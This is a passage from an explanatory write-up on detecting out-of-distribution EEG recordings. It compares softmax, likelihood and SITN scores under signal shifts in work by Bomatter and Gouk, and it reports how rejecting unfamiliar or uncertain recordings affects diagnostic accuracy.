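| Slow waves removed | 0.446 | 0.285 | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.872 |
| Fast waves removed | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Average of 15 settings | 0.523 | 0.588 | 0.522 | 0.693 | 0.903 |

The softmax score was close to chance, as the feature split predicts for a change in background. But the plain likelihood had almost the same average. It was excellent at detecting a new reference scheme and far worse than chance when the change made the signal smoother. Most of the generative side's advantage came from SITN, which tests whether the noise recovered from an input looks random. The averages on CAUEEG were similar, at 0.463 for softmax, 0.507 for likelihood and 0.911 for SITN. Bomatter and Gouk helped develop SITN, so an independent test would be useful.

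Whether the pattern holds therefore depends on the score. The best density-based detector easily beat the classifier-based ones on changed signals, but modeling the inputs was not enough by itself to do this. No test used a diagnosis missing from training, so the other half of the pattern is untested here.

Bomatter and Gouk conclude that standard discriminative methods cannot reliably detect outliers in EEG data under realistic covariate shifts. They suggest that such methods do well on image benchmarks because some train on example outliers and because the tests mostly use new classes. The second reason seems more important, since the softmax score reached about 80% on ImageNet-OOD without training on outliers.

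They also measured what detection does for the diagnosis. The classifier was 80.5% accurate on ordinary TUAB recordings and 67.5% accurate on an equal mixture of ordinary recordings and ones with a doubled sampling rate. Its accuracy on the altered half was therefore about 54.5%, barely better than guessing. They then let the system withhold answers, using SITN to reject unfamiliar recordings, the softmax score to reject uncertain ones, or both:

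| Method of rejection | Ordinary: answered | Ordinary: accuracy | Mixture: answered | Mixture: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Softmax | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

SITN accepted only about 0.5% of the altered recordings but did little to identify difficult cases among the ordinary ones. The softmax score improved accuracy on ordinary recordings but accepted about 90% of the altered ones, compared with 88% of the ordinary ones.

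Using two separate models avoids HYBOOD's loss of accuracy because the classifier is unchanged. Bomatter and Gouk also set both thresholds without outliers. However, the mixture contains a change that SITN detects almost perfectly. SITN's AUROC was only 0.604 for the mildest removal of slow waves, so at the same threshold it would accept most of those altered recordings.
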